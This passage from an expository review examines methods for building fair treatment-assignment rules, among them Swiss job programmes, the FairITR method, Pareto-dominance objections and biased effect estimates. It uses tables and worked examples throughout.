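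If a feature has few possible values, such as whether someone has a degree, many people share the cutoff value, and the rule may have to select among them at random.

The adjustment gives each feature the same distribution in every group, but combinations of features can still differ. Suppose half of each group has a degree and half is over 40. In group A, the people with degrees are the ones over 40. In group B, nobody over 40 has a degree. A rule that assigns training to people over 40 with degrees will select half of group A and nobody in group B. Bearth and colleagues adjusted the features separately because their joint distribution is hard to estimate.

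They applied the method to 64,262 people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, with gender and nationality as the protected attributes. The rules could use age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. The outcome was the number of months in work during the 31 months after a programme began. In the table, an association of 0 means a person's group is unrelated to their programme, and 1 means it fully determines their programme.

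| Rule | Estimated months in work | Association between group and programme |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.07 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.10 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.46 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.27 |
| Tree with adjusted features and outcome estimates | 17.88 | 0.08 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

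Bearth and colleagues conclude that fairness caused little loss of employment in this case. But there was little gain to lose, since the adjusted tree led to less than half a day more work than a computer course for everyone. The simulated rules also gave everyone a place on a programme, while caseworkers had placed only about a quarter of these people. The loss could be larger if places were limited.

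The study also identified who gained and who lost when the adjusted tree replaced the one that merely left out gender and nationality. In the test data, 577 people were in clusters that lost one or two months of work on average, and 595 were in clusters that gained about as much. Judging by the cluster averages, the clusters that lost included about 330 women and 200 foreign nationals, and the clusters that gained included about 320 women and 190 foreign nationals. The programmes became more evenly distributed, but there is no sign that women or foreign nationals did better as a result.

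### Constraining the rule itself

Frauen and colleagues build constraints into the search for a rule, using neural networks.

1. One network condenses a person's features, leaving out the protected attribute, into a short summary.
2. A second network predicts the outcome from the summary, and a third tries to guess the person's group from it. The first network learns to write summaries that help the second but leave the third guessing at random. Any rule based on such a summary treats the groups at equal rates.
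3. A fourth network turns the summary into a probability of treatment and looks for the rule with the best estimated average outcome. To make results more equal, the analyst can subtract a penalty for the gap between the groups' average outcomes. For max-min fairness, the network maximises the worse-off group's average outcome instead.

They tested the method on 3,000 simulated people in a setting based on lending. The table compares the best possible unconstrained rule with three constrained ones.

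| Rule | Average outcome, everyone | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equal treatment rates | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Equal rates and a penalty on the outcome gap | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Equal rates and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

No constraint improved either group's results. Equal treatment rates reduced the worse-off group's outcome to almost nothing. A rule that can't use group membership has to treat similar people alike, even if the treatment helps those in one group and harms those in the other. Max-min fairness restored the worse-off group's outcome but halved the better-off group's. Frauen and colleagues write that it raised the worse-off group's result above the level without constraints, but their figures are 0.73 with max-min fairness and 0.74 without constraints. As noted earlier, max-min fairness can't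 improve on the best unconstrained rule when treatment places are unlimited.

Another test of the method used data from the Oregon health insurance experiment to decide who should get public insurance if the aim is to lower medical costs. The unconstrained rule scored 0.101 for men and 0.165 for women, where higher is better. Requiring equal treatment rates lowered the scores to 0.093 and 0.160, and adding max-min fairness gave 0.100 and 0.157. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but again neither group did better with constraints than without them.

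### When equal treatment and equal results can coexist

Bian and colleagues work out when a rule can give people with the same recorded features both the same chance of treatment and the same average result, whatever their group. This is possible only if neither group is ahead both with and without the treatment. Suppose that among applicants with the same features, these shares would find work:

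| | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 60% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% |

If the office trains a random half of each group, 50% of each group will find work. This is the only rule that is fair in both senses, because no other equal training rate gives the groups equal employment. But if the office has enough places, it could train everyone, and then 60% of group A and 70% of group B would find work, so both groups would be better off than if it trained half.

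Now suppose that only 50% of group B would find work with the course. Group A then has the higher job rate with or without the course, so no rule can achieve both kinds of equality. The office could still equalise results by training everyone in group B and half of group A, which again gives 50% in both. Compared with training everyone, this lowers group A's job rate by 10 points and leaves group B's unchanged.

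Exact equality is usually impossible, so Bian and colleagues look for compromises. Their method finds the rules that no other rule beats on both kinds of fairness, then chooses the one with the best average outcome.

The researchers tested their method on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme. The best rule would have admitted everyone, so men and women did not compete for places until the researchers capped admissions at 179. With the cap, the compromise lowered the estimated share who went on to work in start-ups from 23% to 22%. The measure of unequal treatment fell from 0.68 to 0.09, and the measure of unequal results from 0.12 to 0.06. These estimates are fragile because only about 50 women had actually been admitted.

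In a second test, on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance records, the compromise reduced the insurer's estimated value by about 8%, from −9.38 to −10.16. Unequal treatment fell from 0.33 to 0.03 and unequal results from 1.14 to 0.18. The records contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and made them depend partly on gender. For both datasets, the researchers reported the gaps between women and men, but not whether women did better than under the unconstrained rule.

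### Constraints compared with dropping the protected attribute

Removing the protected attribute is much simpler than any of these methods. *FairITR* compares the two approaches on three datasets:

- 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart to measure its function. The groups were patients with and without private insurance, and the outcome was survival for 30 days.
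- 64,000 customers of a retailer, which sent them one of two emails or none. The groups were people who had and had not bought women's merchandise in the previous year, and the outcome was a visit to the website.
- 19,435 stroke patients who received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The groups were patients in richer and less rich countries, and the outcome was being alive and independent after six months.

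The new method trains a treatment rule together with a network for predicting each person's group, whereas Frauen and colleagues first make the features fair and then learn the rule. It also penalises correlation between a person's group and the rule's scores for each treatment. The table compares it with an adapted version of Frauen and colleagues' method and with one conventional method. Each cell shows the estimated share of people with the good outcome, followed by the disparity in treatment, which is the share of one group that would have to switch treatments to match the other.

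| Method | Catheter | Emails | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 36.2%, 4.6 points | 18.3%, 16.9 points | 37.7%, 11.9 points |
| Conventional, attribute dropped | 36.1%, 4.5 points | 18.4%, 21.2 points | 37.7%, 6.6 points |
| Frauen and colleagues, adapted | 35.2%, 2.6 points | 18.3%, 3.1 points | 38.2%, 5.8 points |
| *FairITR* | 35.7%, 1.2 points | 18.3%, 4.8 points | 38.4%, 3.7 points |

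Dropping the attribute reduced the disparity in the stroke data but not in the email data, where it rose from 16.9 to 21.2 points, a change within the margin of error. With another conventional method, the disparity there was 50 points with the attribute and 48 without it. Other features, like the postcodes in the earlier example, can still reveal a person's group.

In the Swiss study, when Bearth and colleagues measured employment only in the second year after a programme began, or only in the last year on record, the tree that used gender and nationality distributed programmes more evenly than the tree without them. Ascarza and Israeli also warn that removing protected attributes can increase disparities and make them harder to detect.

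*FairITR* compared results with and without its fairness constraints on the email and stroke data, and the share of good outcomes differed by less than 1% of its value. But the study doesn't report outcomes for each group separately. A patient without private insurance might have a more equal chance of getting the catheter and still be no more likely to survive.

### The objection that everyone could do better

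Nilforoshan and colleagues object that decision-makers would almost always reject rules that meet counterfactual equalized odds or principal fairness, however much they value diversity. A rule is Pareto dominated if there is another rule that needs no more places, that at least one of these decision-makers prefers, and that none of them likes less. It is strongly dominated if all of them prefer the other rule.

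Suppose a course gets everyone who takes it a job. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and in each group 50 need the course to find work and 50 would find work anyway. Group A's files show exactly who needs it. Group B's files only divide the applicants into two halves of 50, with 40 who need the course in the first half and 10 in the second. The course has 100 places in total.

The sensible choice in group B is to train the first half, which reaches 80% of the people who need the course and 20% of those who don't. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the same percentages in group A, so the office has to turn away ten people there who it knows need the course and train ten who it knows don't.

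| Rule | Places for A and B | Extra jobs in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that meets counterfactual equalized odds | 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 |
| Alternative | 49 and 51 | 49 and 40.2 |

The alternative trains 49 people in group A who need the course, everyone in the first half of group B, and one person chosen at random from the second half of group B. It creates more jobs in both groups and gives group B more places. Anyone who cares about jobs, group B or both should prefer it.

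Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem also applies to criteria based on how a person would have been treated in another group. The exceptions depend on coincidences that a tiny change in the population would remove.

The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal selection rates both among people who need help and among people who don't. An efficient rule selects the most promising candidates in each group, down to some cutoff, so with two groups the office has two cutoffs to choose. The number of places and the requirement of equal rates among people who need help already determine both cutoffs. The rates among people who don't need help can then be equal only by coincidence.

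The researchers illustrated the theorem with 100,000 imaginary college applicants. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. The researchers looked for the best admissions policy under each criterion, scoring a policy 1 point for each graduate plus 0.25 for each student admitted from the disadvantaged group. All of these policies were strongly dominated.

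Counterfactual predictive parity is a weaker criterion that can avoid the problem. It requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. But it also failed in the simulation, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it fails in a common type of case where the disadvantaged group has lower average graduation rates.

### Group-specific thresholds and the Pareto frontier

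The theorem doesn't cover equal treatment rates. An office can reach equal rates by ranking people within each group and treating the same share from the top of each list. If this gives the disadvantaged group more places than it would get under a rule that only maximised the total benefit, the equal-rate rule is not dominated. Some people would prefer the larger total, but others would accept a smaller one to give that group more places.

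Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every undominated rule has this form, with a separate threshold for each group. Someone who wants to help a group should therefore lower its threshold and state how much benefit they are willing to give up. This requires the office to use group membership openly, which anti-discrimination law may restrict. Frauen and colleagues forbid the use of group membership by definition, which helps explain why the worse-off group lost so much under equal rates in their simulation. The Swiss trees have separate cutoffs for each group, but these apply to age and earnings, not to predicted effects.

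According to Bearth and colleagues, the method in *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2023) first finds the Pareto frontier, the set of rules under which no group can do better without another doing worse. It only then chooses the least unfair rule in that set. This avoids constraints that harm everybody, like the one in Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation.

The approach is most useful when places are scarce. In the earlier example with 350 places for 700 responders, three rules gave every place to a responder. All three are on the frontier, so the office can use a fairness criterion to choose among them without wasting a place. If the office has room for everyone who would gain, it has no such choice to make. Bearth and colleagues prefer to allow rules off the frontier, because they think a decision-maker may reasonably accept a worse result for one group to make access fairer.

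### When the estimated effects are wrong

The theorem and the frontier both assume the true effects are known. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them is difficult. If one group's estimates are biased, a rule that looks dominated may be better.

In the earlier example of hidden confounding, the course raised everyone's chance of getting a job by 10 percentage points, but the model predicted a gain of 10 points for group A and a loss of 2 for group B. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for 1,000 places.

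| Rule | Places for A and B | Extra jobs predicted | Actual extra jobs | Actual extra jobs in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted effect | 1,000 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal treatment rates | 500 and 500 | 40 | 100 | 50 |

A constraint on treatment rates can protect a group from biased effect estimates because it doesn't depend on them. Here, equal treatment rates across groups lose no jobs overall and bring group B 50 more, although the biased effect estimates predict a loss of 60 jobs overall and harm to group B.

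But if the course actually lowered group B's chances by 2 points, the group would lose 10 jobs under the same constraint, and the office's records could look exactly the same in either case. Kim and Zubizarreta's constraint carries the same risk because it forces the two predictions towards each other. This helps if the difference between them is false and does harm if it is real, as in their simulation.

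Constraints on results have a different weakness, which is that the analyst checks them with the same biased estimates. Suppose the office has enough places for everyone, wants the groups' job rates to be within 5 points of each other, and trains everyone with a positive predicted effect. It trains all of group A, 50% of whom find work, and nobody in group B. From the records, the analyst estimates that 46% of group B will find work without the course, so the estimated gap is 4 points and the rule meets the constraint.

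In reality, 40% of group B find work without the course. The recorded figure is too high because most of the people caseworkers left untrained were motivated. The true gap is 10 points. The rule also appears to meet max-min fairness, because training seems to make group B worse off in the records. In fact, training everyone would have raised group B's job rate to 50%.

Frauen and colleagues prove limits on how far a rule's true results can fall short of the estimates when data are scarce. These limits assume no hidden confounding, so they don't apply here. A rule that treats both groups at equal rates in the data may also fail to do so among applicants if the records don't represent them, for the same reason as in the bank example.

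### Tests against randomised data

Only some of these studies tested their rules on data from a randomised trial, which rules out hidden confounding.

| Study | Real data | Randomised | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Zubizarreta | Pretrial release | No | No |
| Bearth and colleagues | Swiss job programmes | No | Makeup of winners and losers |
| Frauen and colleagues | Oregon health insurance | Yes | Yes |
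| Bian and colleagues | Car insurance, entrepreneurship | Not described as such | Only the gap |
| *FairITR* | Catheter, emails, stroke | Emails and stroke only | No |

BEAT's inventors also ran an online experiment, with 3,146 participants.

The randomised tests in the table show that constraints can make treatment more equal with little loss in the average outcome. They provide little evidence about biased records, because the researchers trained and tested each rule on parts of the same dataset. In the stroke trial, for example, treatment was assigned at random, so the training data did not reflect doctors treating patients from one group differently for unrecorded reasons. The observational tests are also limited, because any bias in the training records would also be present in the test records.

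For a stronger test, researchers could train two rules on observational records, one with a fairness constraint and one without, then use a trial of the same treatment to estimate how each group fares under both. They could try this with the Women's Health Initiative data for groups such as older women or ethnic minorities, if enough of them took part in the trial.
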